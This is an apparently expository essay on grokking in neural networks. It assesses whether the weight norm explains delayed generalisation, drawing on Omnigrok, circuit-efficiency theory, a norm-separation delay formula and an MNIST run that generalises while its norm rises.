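# Progress measures for grokking: why the weight norm falls short and what tracks delayed generalisation

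## What grokking is and what a progress measure must show

Grokking is a pattern in how some neural networks learn. The network answers its training examples almost perfectly early on, but for a long time it does little better than guessing on all other examples. Then, often thousands of steps later, it learns to answer those correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the pattern in *Grokking*, after observing it in small networks that learned arithmetic tables.

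During the long delay between memorisation and generalisation, training accuracy is at its maximum and test accuracy is near chance, so a run that will generalise in another 50,000 steps looks much like one that never will. A progress measure is a number computed from the network itself that is meant to distinguish the two, or at least to change while accuracy stays flat. The oldest candidate is the overall size of the weights.

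### The modular addition task

Most experiments on grokking use modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1 for some prime p, and has to output (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, the inputs 90 and 20 give 13. There are p² pairs, so for p = 97 the whole task fits in a table of 9,409 cells. The experimenter picks a fraction of the cells at random for training and keeps the rest for testing.

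The network receives each number as a symbol, with no information about its digits or order, and Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in a Sudoku. A network that has only memorised its training cells can only guess at the blanks, and will be right about one time in 97. Memorising is also easy for their network, a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with about 400,000 parameters outside its embeddings, or about forty for every cell of the table.

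The curve that made grokking famous comes from division modulo 97 rather than addition. With half the table in the training set, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose before step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level. Power and colleagues chose these settings to show how late generalisation can begin, and they switched off weight decay, the pull towards small weights that most of their other runs used. So the best-known example of grokking occurred without weight decay, which many later explanations rely on.

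In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo p = 113, using weight decay and 30% of the pairs (roughly 3,800 of 12,769). Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low and then climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set, here equal to one step). Many later papers use these curves as a reference. Division is closely related to addition, because a division table modulo p, leaving out zero, is a subtraction table modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. The renaming makes no difference to the network, which isn't told which number each symbol stands for.

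The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. In another of Power and colleagues' tasks, composing permutations of five objects, the median time to generalise grew by 40–50% for each 1% of training data taken away when the network saw around 25–30% of the table. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together and there is no grokking. Model size also matters. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers learned modular division with no delay, even when their estimated capacity was enough to memorise the training set.

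### Measuring the delay

The usual definition takes two thresholds and subtracts:

delay = max(0, t_test − t_train)

Here t_train and t_test are the first steps at which training and test accuracy, respectively, reach their thresholds. A delay of zero means the network did not grok.

Papers use different accuracy thresholds. Song and Ye use 99% for training and 98% for testing, because some of their runs hovered above 98% test accuracy for many epochs before catching up with training accuracy, and they did not want to count those as grokking. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, use 99% and 90%. The choice makes little difference where test accuracy rises steeply. When Truong, Doan and colleagues recomputed the weight norm at the moment of generalisation with test thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%, it changed by less than 2%. On tasks where test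 accuracy rises slowly, the threshold can determine whether a run counts as grokking. Papers also differ in how they report the time to generalise, with some measuring it from the start of training and others from memorisation. The two figures are close when memorisation is fast, as it usually is in these tasks.

### Logits, the weight norm and weight decay

For each input the network outputs one raw score per possible answer, 113 of them when p = 113. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

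pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network predicts the answer with the highest logit, and the usual training loss is −log of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Doubling every logit leaves the predictions, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it makes the network more confident, which lowers the loss if the predictions are right. A network with 100% training accuracy can therefore keep lowering its training loss by growing its weights.

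The weight norm measures how large the weights are overall:

‖W‖ = √(Σ wᵢ²)

The sum usually runs over all weight matrices, though papers differ on whether they include biases, and some report the squared norm. Before training, the weights are random numbers, commonly with a spread of about 1/√m for a neuron with m inputs. The initialisation scale is a constant that multiplies these starting values, so a scale of 8 gives a starting norm eight times the standard one.

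Weight decay pulls the norm down. In AdamW, the optimiser behind most of these experiments, each step changes a weight w as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·g̃

The learning rate η sets the step size, λ is the weight decay, and g̃ is the gradient of the loss after AdamW has smoothed it and divided it by its own recent magnitude. With the common settings η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the decay term removes 0.1% of every weight at each step. By itself, this would halve the norm in about 700 steps, but the gradient keeps pushing weights up wherever that lowers the loss, and the norm settles where the two balance. Some papers write the shrinking factor as 1 − λ, without η, so a value of λ from one paper does not always carry over to another.

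*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives the best-known explanation of grokking, attributing the delay in generalisation to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

The idea of a progress measure comes from a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible subsets, and the product over any wrong subset is uncorrelated with the label, so a partly correct subset predicts no better than chance. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task. For nearly all of them, the error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then dropped quickly to zero.

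The mathematics suggests that the network finds the right subset gradually. At the start of training, the gradient is slightly different on the k relevant inputs than on the rest, and training amplifies this difference step by step. The loss does not reflect this progress until the relevant weights outgrow all the others. The experiments also provide evidence against a random search, which would sometimes succeed early. None of a million trials did. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different random examples finished at similar times, so the finishing time depended mostly on the starting weights.

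Barak and colleagues made the amplification visible by plotting the largest distance any single weight moved from its starting value, max |w(t) − w(0)|. A weight that receives only noise drifts in proportion to √t, whereas a weight with a consistent push moves in proportion to t and eventually determines the maximum. The curve rises while the loss is flat, and it looks different when the network trains on pure noise.

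Most of these runs drew fresh examples at every step, so there was no training set to memorise and, strictly speaking, no grokking. The same task produced grokking with a small fixed training set and suitable weight decay.

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure loosely, as any function of the state of training that carries information about the time left until convergence. They note that this definition allows trivial measures. For example, if a program works through a fixed list of candidates until it finds the right one, the number of steps taken so far qualifies. Nanda and colleagues use a stricter definition, requiring metrics that "precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and that vary more smoothly than it does. Much of the later literature falls between these two definitions.

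### Five questions for any measure

It is easy to find a measure whose curve bends near the time a network starts to generalise. During a typical run with weight decay, the norm changes, neurons become inactive, the loss shrinks and the step count rises, and all of these correlate with test accuracy to some degree. The following questions separate measures that add information from those that merely change over the same period.

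1. *Does it move before test accuracy?* A measure that moves at the same step as test accuracy may still describe what changed inside the network, but it gives no warning. The comparison needs some care, since a smooth curve always seems to start earlier than a steep one if one looks closely enough. The size of the early movement, set against its ordinary variation between runs, matters more than the first visible bend.

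2. *Does it stay still when no generalisation follows?* This calls for control runs, which many papers omit. Barak and colleagues' comparison with noise is one model. Power and colleagues supply another without meaning to: the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalised within their budget, even with 95% of the table for training, and the network just memorised. If a measure follows the same course there as on modular addition, it is tracking memorisation, weight decay or the passage of time.

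3. *Does it work across tasks and training settings?* Some measures need the solution in hand. Nanda and colleagues built theirs from the particular algorithm that their networks learn for modular addition, and such a measure needs fresh analysis for each new task. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, proposed three general ones for that reason. Training settings matter as much as tasks. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grok modular addition and subtraction with no weight decay while their norm keeps rising, so a rule that waits for the norm to fall would miss them. The examples themselves also need checking: Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, argue that the delay in a well-known experiment on handwritten digits is an artefact of an unusual training set-up.

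4. *Does it change when the weights are merely rescaled?* Take a network of ReLU layers without biases (ReLU passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero). Halving every weight in its three layers divides all logits by eight and changes no prediction. The weight norm halves. So may other measures, or they may shift in less obvious ways: a count of neuron outputs below a fixed threshold can go up although the network gives exactly the same answers. Under weight decay the norm often falls for much of the run, and a measure that depends on scale can inherit that fall and pass for an independent discovery. The remedy is to rescale the weights of a finished network and compute the measure again, which takes seconds.

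5. *Does forcing it to change alter the delay?* Here the experimenter sets the quantity by hand and watches when the network generalises. How one forces it matters. Truong and colleagues found that holding the norm at a chosen value after every step changed the time to generalise a great deal, whereas rescaling the weights once and letting go left it within about 15% of the untouched run, because training soon restored the norm. A failed one-off push is therefore weak evidence that a quantity does not matter.

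### Tracking, predicting and causing

Papers on grokking often conflate three claims about a measure, although evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

A measure tracks generalisation if the two move together over a training run, which we can check by plotting both after the run ends. The measure can therefore use information that is only available at the end. For instance, computing the measures of Nanda and colleagues at epoch 5,000 requires knowing which components the network will use at the end of training. These measures are good evidence about how the solution forms, but they don't forecast it, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump in generalisation will come.

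Prediction is harder because it requires a rule, fixed beforehand and applied to new runs, that uses only information available at step t to predict whether or when test accuracy will rise. The rule must also predict better than the training fraction alone, which largely determines the delay. A measure that correlates with the delay across runs with different training fractions may add no information beyond what the experimenter knew before training.

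A measure can predict grokking well without causing it. On sparse parity, for example, adding a large number to one irrelevant weight would instantly raise max |w(t) − w(0)| without bringing the network any closer to finding the right subset. The growth of the relevant weights drives learning there, and the maximum is informative only because nothing else makes it grow so steadily in undisturbed training. A quantity can also influence the delay but predict it poorly, if something else varies more from run to run. The weight-norm explanation is a causal claim, so no number of plots showing the norm falling as test accuracy rises can settle it.

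## The weight-norm explanation: Omnigrok

A network can fit a small training set at almost any large weight norm, but Liu and colleagues argue that it generalises only at norms within a limited range. If training starts above that range, the network memorises first and generalises once its norm has fallen into the range. On this account, the delay is the time the norm takes to fall.

### Training and test loss at a fixed norm

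A set of weights W has a length, which is the norm ‖W‖, and a direction. To isolate the effect of the length, Liu and colleagues define the reduced loss. For each norm w, they look for the direction that gives the lowest training loss:

reduced training loss at w = min L_train(W), over all W with ‖W‖ = w

The reduced test loss at w is the test loss of the same network, so the search never uses test examples. In practice, Omnigrok trains a network in the usual way but rescales its weights back to norm w after every step, and treats the end point as the minimum.

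The reduced training loss looks like an L when plotted against the weight norm. Networks with very small norms can't fit the data, so the loss starts high, then falls to near zero and stays there. In principle it cannot rise again, because one can always increase the norm by adding weights that have no effect on the output. The reduced test loss looks like a U. It is high on the left for the same reason as the training loss, and high on the right because the optimiser finds solutions there that fit the training examples but fail on others. Weight vectors with the same norm form a sphere, so the bottom of the U corresponds to a spherical shell in weight space, whose typical radius is the critical norm, ‖W‖c.

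At weight norms larger than the shell's, the training loss is flat while the test loss is not. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to move a network that memorises at a large norm towards the shell. Something else has to reduce the norm, and weight decay is the obvious candidate.

A ReLU network that generalises can have any weight norm above some minimum, because multiplying one layer's weights by β and the next layer's by 1/β changes the norm but leaves every output the same. A commenter raised this problem with the idea of a best norm in an online discussion, *Paper summary: Omnigrok, Grokking Beyond Algorithmic Data*, and one of Omnigrok's authors agreed that the relationship between norm and generalisation is imperfect. The author suggested treating the claim as one about density. When training starts from standard weights multiplied by a constant, optimisers tend to find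 generalising solutions at some norms and memorising ones at others, although both kinds may exist at every norm. The author added that the gap between training and test performance often appears only when the training set is small, but did not know why.

This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it makes the norm less useful as a measure. We can't interpret a norm of 40 unless we also know the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

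### How long the norm takes to fall

Suppose a network has memorised its training set, so that the gradient is close to zero. The AdamW update then does little except multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps the norm is

‖W(t)‖ = ‖W₀‖ · (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ ‖W₀‖ · exp(−ηλt)

where ‖W₀‖ is the starting norm. Setting the left side equal to ‖W‖c and solving for t gives the predicted delay:

t ≈ ln(‖W₀‖ / ‖W‖c) / (ηλ)

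With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the norm shrinks by a fraction of 0.00001 per step, so halving it takes ln 2 / 0.00001, or about 69,000 steps. A network that starts at nine times the critical norm needs about 220,000 steps to reach it. Raising λ to 1 divides both figures by a hundred. The starting norm matters much less than λ because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the starting norm. For example, starting at four times the critical norm instead of twice only doubles the number of steps.

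The formula predicts that the delay should be inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data should hardly depend on it. Without weight decay or anything else to shrink the weights, the network should never generalise. A network that starts at or below the critical norm should generalise without delay.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves a version of this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. The model has many more features than training examples, so the data constrain only part of the weight vector. Gradient descent quickly adjusts the part that affects predictions on the training examples. The other part has no effect on the training loss but worsens predictions on new inputs, and only weight decay shrinks it, by a fraction ηλ per step.

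Their bound on the time to fit does not depend on λ, while their bound on the time to generalise grows as 1/λ and as the logarithm of the initial weight variance. With 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and an error threshold of 0.01, generalisation should come no earlier than about step 12,000. The times they measured changed with each setting as the bounds predict, and a small ReLU network trained to output zero showed the same pattern.

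In ridge regression, then, the total norm is a proxy for the part of the starting weights that the data never correct. Because the model's features are fixed, we can always identify that part of the weight vector. A deep network's features change during training, so the total norm may no longer be a good proxy.

### From toy regression to digits and molecules

Liu and colleagues first tested the account on a regression task. A randomly initialised network, the teacher, labelled 100 random inputs, and a second network, the student, learned to reproduce the labels. Both had two hidden layers of 100 tanh units. The reduced test loss was lowest when the student's norm was about the standard starting norm, which was also the teacher's. They counted an output as correct if its error was below 0.01, so that they could plot accuracy as in a classification task.

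Students initialised at half the standard scale generalised quickly regardless of weight decay. At twice the standard scale, they failed to generalise with λ = 0, generalised late with λ = 0.03 and generalised sooner with λ = 1. In a finer sweep between 0.03 and 1, the number of steps needed to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, while the number needed to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. This matches the formula's prediction, but the task is close to ideal for the formula because the teacher's weights are a generalising solution with a known norm.

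The best-known demonstration uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A standard network learns MNIST without a noticeable delay. To create a delay, Liu and colleagues trained on a random subset of 1,000 images and multiplied the standard starting weights by a constant well above 1. The network had three layers of width 200 with ReLU activations. They trained it with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, in batches of 200 images, and used squared error instead of the usual classification loss, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. The network soon fitted the 1,000 images, but its test accuracy improved only much later.

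With more training images, the range of good weight norms widens and the delay shrinks or disappears. Squared error makes the range narrower than the usual loss does. When Liu and colleagues switched to the usual loss, they had to multiply the starting weights by 100 and cut the training set to 200 images. Test accuracy then rose early to 30–40%, stayed there for a long time and finally reached about 75%, which is a less clean kind of delay.

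They also varied λ on MNIST, with starting weights nine times the standard size. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to λ between roughly 0.1 and 1. At lower values the network generalised sooner than this relationship predicts. Liu and colleagues suggest the reason may be implicit regularisation, which is any tendency of training itself to favour simpler solutions without an explicit penalty.

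The delay was less pronounced on two further tasks. On film reviews, a recurrent network with starting weights six times the standard size and weight decay λ = 1 fitted 1,000 reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000. The comparison run generalised early, but it changed two things at once by using standard starting weights and no weight decay.

The second task was to predict a property of molecules from the QM9 database. With 200 training molecules, starting weights three times the standard size and no weight decay, test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. According to the formula, this network should never have generalised, just as the unregularised student never did. Liu and colleagues conclude that some implicit regulariser must have been present, but their evidence for it is the late generalisation that it is supposed to explain. Without an independent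 measurement of that regulariser, the account cannot predict the delay at λ = 0, because any delay would be consistent with it. The problem also arises in later experiments on MNIST, where one network generalises while its norm rises.

### Why arithmetic needs no enlarged weights

On modular addition, networks grok from standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the vectors the network uses to represent the input symbols. If these vectors are random, the later layers have to learn each of roughly p² pairs separately, whereas with well-ordered vectors they only have to distinguish about p cases, which takes smaller weights. A starting norm that suits random vectors is therefore too large for well-ordered ones.

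Omnigrok illustrates this with a simplified model of ordinary addition, varying both the norm and the messiness of the vectors. At large norms the training loss barely depends on messiness, so training does almost nothing to tidy the vectors. As weight decay shrinks the norm, the network reaches a boundary where messy vectors no longer fit the training data. From there, the training loss is lower for tidier vectors, so the network moves along the boundary towards the generalising solution. The total time is still inversely proportional to ηλ, with an extra term for the movement along the boundary. The boundary led to the generalising solution with 45 or 55 training examples but not with 25 or 35, where longer training would not have helped.

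This version of the account is more convincing than the one with a shell alone because it gives a reason why small norms matter: they rule out memorisation and so force the network to find a better representation. It also gives the norm a smaller role, since in this version the representation determines whether the network generalises and the norm mostly controls when it starts to improve.

A one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, behaved roughly as expected. Its norm rose, peaked while the network was memorising, and fell below its starting value as the network generalised. In a second run, Liu and colleagues started the transformer at 0.8 times its standard norm and held the norm there throughout training. Training and test accuracy then improved almost together. This is direct evidence that the norm plays a causal role, but it comes from only one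 norm value, whereas the 2026 clamp experiments cover a range.

There is also some doubt about why fixing the weight norm works. A commenter in the online discussion pointed out that a network with a fixed norm cannot lower its training loss just by scaling up all its weights, which might be enough to push it towards solutions that generalise. The reduced-loss curves for the same transformer suggest that this is not the whole reason, because any fixed norm would then work, yet the test loss is still U-shaped across fixed norms.

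Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, repeated the MNIST and modular addition experiments and found that the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises. The two curves don't change together, and Tan and Huang conclude that a falling norm is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

Omnigrok's argument for sufficiency is that a network with smaller weights, and a training loss that is less sensitive to changes in them, responds less to small changes in its input, so it will classify a test example correctly if a similar training example is close enough. This makes sense for images of digits but is hard to apply to modular addition, where changing one of the two numbers always changes the answer, so a pair's nearest neighbours in the table don't indicate its answer.

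### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a different reason for the norm to fall. They call any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits a circuit, and suppose that a network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising one at the same time. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces logits of the same size with a smaller weight norm. Once training accuracy is perfect, larger logits still reduce the loss, but weight decay penalises the weights needed to produce them. Training can then reduce both the loss and the weight norm by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

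On this view, grokking requires a generalising circuit that exists alongside the memorising one, is more efficient, and takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues checked in a small simulation that these three conditions are enough. They replaced the two circuits with fixed lookup tables that gave the same answers on training inputs but different answers on test inputs. Gradient descent learned only how strongly to weight each table.

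With all three conditions in place, the generalising table was growing noticeably by about step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising one, and test loss fell late. When Varma and colleagues made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell. When the network learned both tables at the same speed, there was no delay. They present the simulation as a check on their reasoning, not as a model of real networks, because it has both circuits built in from the start.

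The theory also explains why the amount of training data matters. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional example, whereas a generalising circuit stays the same because it already gives the right answer for new examples. So there should be a critical training-set size above which the generalising circuit is more efficient. This size should not depend on λ, provided there is some weight decay, because λ penalises both circuits alike. Weight decay may still change how long the network takes to switch.

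Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions that followed. The first was that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it is trained further on far fewer examples than the critical number, and its test accuracy did collapse. The second was that a network trained on close to the critical number may end up with a mixture of the two circuits. In one such run, test accuracy rose late but stopped at 83%.

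In both accounts, the norm falls around the time of generalisation, but for different reasons. In Omnigrok, weight decay lowers the norm, which makes generalisation possible. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, the total norm falls because the generalising table is replacing a less efficient one. We therefore can't tell which account is right from a curve of the norm over training.

The efficiency account also suggests a better measure, which is the norm needed to produce logits of a given size. But computing this for each circuit requires separating the two circuits first, which is far harder than summing squared weights.

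### A formula for the delay, and its test

The most explicit version of the weight-norm explanation comes from Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They work with the squared norm, V = ‖W‖², and predict that the delay is proportional to

log(V_mem / V_post) / (ηλ)

where V_mem is the squared norm when the network has memorised its training set and V_post is the squared norm after it has generalised. This differs from the Omnigrok formula mainly in its starting point. It counts from the norm at memorisation, which can be much larger than the norm before training.

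Truong, Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on half of the modular addition table. For p = 97, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, an exponential curve with a constant floor almost perfectly fitted the fall in the squared weight norm V between memorisation and generalisation. The fitted rate was 0.0014 per step, and they attribute the excess over ηλ = 0.001 to AdamW speeding up the decay. But if weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, it multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)², a rate of 0.002. The norm therefore fell more slowly than it would under weight decay alone, as expected if the gradient was still increasing the size of the weights.

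In their main test, they varied λ and did ten runs at each value. The last column in the table below shows the delay multiplied by λ and divided by log(V_mem / V_post). If the formula holds, this rescaled delay should be the same in every row. Pure weight decay would make it 1/(2η), or 500.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean step at which they generalised | V_mem | V_post | log(V_mem / V_post) | Rescaled delay |
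|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 1.94 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 2.37 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 2.40 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 2.28 | 434 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | about 0 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – | – |

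Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the formula gets the order of magnitude right. All the rescaled delays are within about 25% of 500, which is impressive for an argument that treats the network only as a shrinking vector. But they fall steadily from 625 to 434, and with ten runs per row that difference is too large to be chance. Measured from memorisation, the delay is about 12 times as long at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1, whereas the formula predicts a factor of about 8.5.

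The runs at λ = 0.01 and below provide little evidence either way. Truong, Truong and colleagues stopped them after 15,000 steps and attribute the failures to the lack of a gap between V_mem and V_post. But at λ = 0.01 the formula implies a wait of around 100,000 steps, and the norm was still falling when the runs ended.

The formula does worse when the learning rate changes. With λ fixed at 1, cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should make generalisation take 20 times as long, but the mean time rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of nearly 120. Truong, Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorisation may also depend on η. But the norm appears inside a logarithm, so explaining the remaining factor of six this way would require V_mem to be hundreds of thousands of times V_post, compared with about ten times in the table above.

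Modular multiplication shows a similar discrepancy. At p = 97 and the same settings, the delay was about 3.5 times as long as for addition, while the logarithm of the norm ratio was only about 1.2 times as large. Something about the task other than the norm ratio must account for most of the difference in delay.

Truong, Truong and colleagues also used the formula to forecast the remaining delay, estimating V_post and the rate of decay from the first 100 steps after memorisation. Unlike most measures in the literature, the forecast uses no information from the end of training. They tested it on 60 runs with different random seeds and the same training settings, although 50 of the runs had an extra input symbol, which raised V_mem. The forecast was off by 35% on average and was too long in 57 of the runs. The actual delays varied by only about 19% (the standard deviation as a share of the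 mean), so guessing the average delay from a few earlier runs would have been more accurate.

The row for λ = 2 is the hardest to reconcile with the explanation. Truong, Truong and colleagues state as a theorem that a delay requires V_mem > V_post, and they describe this row as a case of too much weight decay, in which the mechanism stops working. Yet three of the ten networks generalised, after about 44,000 steps on average, with a squared norm of about 600 both at memorisation and afterwards. A slowly shrinking norm can't account for that long a wait, because at λ = 2 and η = 0.001 weight decay halves the norm in about 350 steps. The reported norms and step count are averages, so the three networks may have differed from the other seven, and the step count includes the time they took to memorise, but neither caveat makes the explanation much more plausible.

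## An MNIST network that generalises while its norm rises

Golechha trained a network on handwritten digits that generalised even though its weight norm kept rising. If grokking depended on the weight norm falling, this network should never have got past memorisation. The result is the most direct contradiction of the weight-norm explanation so far, though it comes from a single run in a five-page workshop paper.

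### Rewarding larger weights

Golechha started from the Omnigrok recipe for MNIST, with the same ReLU network, the same number of training images (1,000), and starting weights eight times the standard size. Training used AdamW for 100,000 steps with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, and each step used all 1,000 images instead of Omnigrok's batches of 200. In this default run, the network memorised the images long before it generalised, and its norm fell.

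For the second run, Golechha changed the loss from L to

L′ = L − δ Σ wᵢ²

with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training minimises L′, so the subtracted term favours larger weights. Weight decay stayed on. The network again memorised first and generalised late, but this time its norm kept rising.

Golechha reports the norm only in charts, where the axis labels run from 40 to 80 for the default run and from 100 to 400 for the modified one. Arithmetic supports these readings. A network of this shape has a norm of about 12 with PyTorch's default starting weights, which Omnigrok uses, so an initialisation scale of 8 gives about 94. Weight decay alone would shrink that to about 34 over 100,000 steps. In the modified run, the norm instead reached more than 30 times its value under PyTorch's default starting weights. According to Omnigrok, this rise should increase test loss, moving the network up the right-hand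 side of the U-shaped curve.

Truong and colleagues describe this result as grokking without weight decay, but Golechha's hyperparameter table lists a weight decay of λ = 0.01. The run shows that a network can generalise while something else raises its norm faster than weight decay shrinks it. It does not test whether a network can grok without weight decay.

### How so small a term can outweigh weight decay

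δ looks far too small to matter. Even at a norm of 400, the extra term lowers the loss by only 0.00003. Under plain gradient descent, it would add 2δηw to each weight per step, while weight decay would remove ηλw, 25 million times as much.

AdamW changes this because it rescales the gradient but not the weight decay. Golechha notes that the optimiser treats the two differently, without working out the consequence. The rest of this calculation is a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper. The rescaled gradient in AdamW's update is

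g̃ = m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In PyTorch's *AdamW*, ε is 10⁻⁸ by default.

Suppose the network has fitted its training images so well that the gradient from the data is practically zero. Only the extra term is left, and its gradient is −2δw, or −4 × 10⁻¹⁰ · w. For weights of ordinary size this is much smaller than ε, so ε dominates the denominator and the update becomes

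−η · (−4 × 10⁻¹⁰ · w) / 10⁻⁸ = +0.04 · ηw

Dividing by 10⁻⁸ makes an otherwise negligible term four times as strong as weight decay, which removes 0.01 · ηw at the same step. The weight therefore grows by 0.03 · ηw, or 0.003% of its value, per step, which multiplies it by e (about 2.7) every 33,000 steps.

The estimate fails while the data gradients are large, because they dominate √v and dividing by it shrinks the extra term to almost nothing. The extra term exceeds weight decay only when √v is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. AdamW's √v also falls slowly after large gradients. With PyTorch's default settings, it takes about 18,000 steps to fall from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, even if the gradient drops to zero immediately.

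On the chart, the norm increased roughly fourfold. If every weight had grown at the estimated rate from the first step, it would have increased about 20-fold, to nearly 1,900. So either most weights grew for only part of the run, or a minority accounted for most of the growth.

### Which weights grew

The second possibility affects how much we can learn from the run. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28-by-28 image, and many pixels near the border are black in every training image. If black is encoded as zero, the first-layer weights attached to those pixels have no effect on the network's training outputs. Their data gradient is exactly zero from the start, so the extra term can enlarge them throughout training.

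Over 100,000 steps, such weights would grow about 20-fold. About 80 always-black pixels out of 784 would then be enough to raise the total norm from 94 to over 400, even if no other weight grew. This is also an estimate. Golechha reports only the total norm, but anyone with the trained network could check the estimate by computing the norm separately for the weights attached to those pixels.

The loss function also affects how the norm can grow. With squared error, the targets are 0 and 1, so if a network that already fits them enlarged all its weights together, its outputs would overshoot, the training loss would rise, and the gradient would push the weights back. The growth has to come mainly from weights, or combinations of weights, that barely change the outputs on the training data. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no such limit, so every layer can grow.

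Golechha describes the loss as cross-entropy throughout the text, but the hyperparameter table lists MSELoss, PyTorch's name for squared error. The table is more plausible, because with cross-entropy Liu and colleagues saw delayed generalisation only when they used much larger starting weights and far fewer images than Golechha did.

If the loss was squared error, the total norm may have risen while the weights that determine the predictions shrank. The run would still refute the claim that the total norm must fall, but not the narrower claim that those weights must shrink. The ridge regression proof by Xu, Vardi and Safran likewise concerns only part of the weight vector.

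### What follows from a rising norm

The MNIST network shows that grokking does not require the total weight norm to fall. The modular arithmetic networks in *When Data Falls Short* are further counterexamples.

The result also limits the norm's usefulness as a measure, as *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) illustrates. The paper tracks the norm in 20 ordinary runs chosen to include fast, medium and slow generalisation. In all fourteen runs with a noticeable delay, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. The paper conjectures that a network generalises when this ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5.

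In Golechha's modified run, the ratio moved away from that threshold and never reached it. The conjecture is imprecise even for ordinary runs. The middle half of the fourteen ratios ranged from 0.31 to 0.54, so about a quarter of the networks generalised while the ratio was still above 0.54. The norm at memorisation did not help predict when a network would generalise (a rank correlation of 0.06), although networks whose norm fell faster did generalise sooner. The latter finding fits the weight-norm explanation, but we would also expect it if a third factor, such as stronger weight decay, sped up both.

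Golechha draws a stronger conclusion, that the experiment proves "weight norms are not the causal explanation behind grokking". This doesn't follow, because a falling norm could bring generalisation forward in most runs even if some networks generalise without it. To test for an effect on the delay, we would have to compare the delay at several values of δ, including zero, with everything else fixed. Golechha trained a pair of networks that could be compared this way but doesn't report when either generalised, and the charts have logarithmic time axes, which make it easy to miss a doubling of the delay. Truong and colleagues did find a large effect on timing when they held the norm at chosen values.

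The run is also only weak evidence against the weaker, density version of Omnigrok's claim from the online discussion. That version allows for generalising solutions at every norm, so it is compatible with a single network that generalises at a norm of 400. Rejecting it would take many runs at large norms and a count of how many generalise.

The experiment also does not show that Golechha's three proposed measures (activation sparsity, absolute weight entropy and approximate local circuit complexity) cause generalisation. It forced the norm upwards but did not control the three measures, so they could correlate with test accuracy when the norm does not and still be by-products of whatever improves it. Golechha suggests testing whether adding differentiable versions of the measures to the loss can control grokking, but leaves this to future work.

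To support the circuit complexity measure, Golechha also included a run with dropout, which switches off a random 30% of neuron outputs at each training step. The delay disappeared, and the labels on the norm axis run only from 80 to 100. So the network generalised promptly at about eight times the standard norm, which is where the default network started and took so long to generalise. This doesn't strictly contradict Liu and colleagues, because they measured their U-shaped test loss without dropout, which changes the solutions that training finds. But it does show that a large norm alone is not enough to delay generalisation.

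### How far to trust the run

Golechha found δ "by a simple manual search" and does not report how many values failed or how they failed. This omission matters more than it would for an ordinary hyperparameter, because if slightly larger values of δ stopped the network from generalising, that would be evidence that the norm does matter.

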